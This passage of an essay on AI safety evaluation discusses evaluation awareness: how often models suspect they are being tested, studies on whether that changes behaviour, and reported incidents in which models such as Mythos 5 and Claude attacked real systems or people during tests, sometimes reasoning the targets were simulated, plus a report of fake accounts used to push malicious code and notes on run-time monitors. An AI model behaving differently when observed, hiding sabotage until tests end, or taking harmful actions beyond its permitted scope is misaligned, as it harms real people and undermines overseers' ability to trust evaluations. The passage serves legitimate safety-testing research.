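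A cautious tester could discard the runs in which the model considers that it might be in a test. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 tests but considers this possibility in 960 of them. All 1,000 runs would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, but using only the other 40 raises it to 7.2%. Even this bound assumes that the model had no unspoken suspicion in those 40 runs and that they resemble real use.

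Discarding them all is probably too strict, because a model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. The 96% would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate in ordinary use. If a model raises the possibility just as often during real work, it has not learned to distinguish real work from tests.

#### Anthropic's own measurements

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked its models' internal activity, as well as their words, for awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%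 for Opus 5.

The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things. The 43% is arguably more worrying because it concerns choices and not just thoughts.

Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness reduces its confidence in its safety results, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect that awareness has on the model's behaviour. If awareness makes a model slightly more polite, the test results need little correction, but if it suppresses sabotage, they could be worthless.

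#### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The best direct evidence comes from an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when observed.

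Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the results substantially. A false description pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

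This suggests that testers should worry more about what a model thinks a test is for than about whether it suspects a test. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning it would otherwise respect. But the result covers only one kind of decision, and it doesn't rule out that a model with something to hide would guess the purpose correctly and behave well until the test was over.

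A dispute about Claude Mythos 5 shows why the effect of test awareness needs measuring. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that, in one scenario, this model behaved more aggressively than any other they tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness may not.

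### Making tests more like real use

Using parts of the real world can make a test more convincing, but it can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests.

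In this case the model made the reverse mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but less often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

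A mistaken belief about being in a simulation can also come from the testers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. After finding these cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Few of those transcripts gave the model any chance to do the same thing, so dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a failure rate. The scan may also have missed cases, since an earlier, smaller one missed one of the four.

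Records of real use are a safer source of realism. Developers can build tests from past tasks, as Jones and colleagues suggest, or compare test results with similar decisions in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do routinely. Both approaches work better for common behaviour than for rare disasters. UK AISI cautions that models may recognise its sabotage tests as evaluations, and that it can try only a limited number of scenarios.

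Developers also monitor agents while they work, which is the nearest equivalent to run-time assurance. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. Because the monitor runs during real use, it doesn't depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests. But no simple threshold separates harmful computer commands from harmless ones the way 45 degrees separates safe pointing from unsafe, so the monitor itself needs testing on a sample. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.
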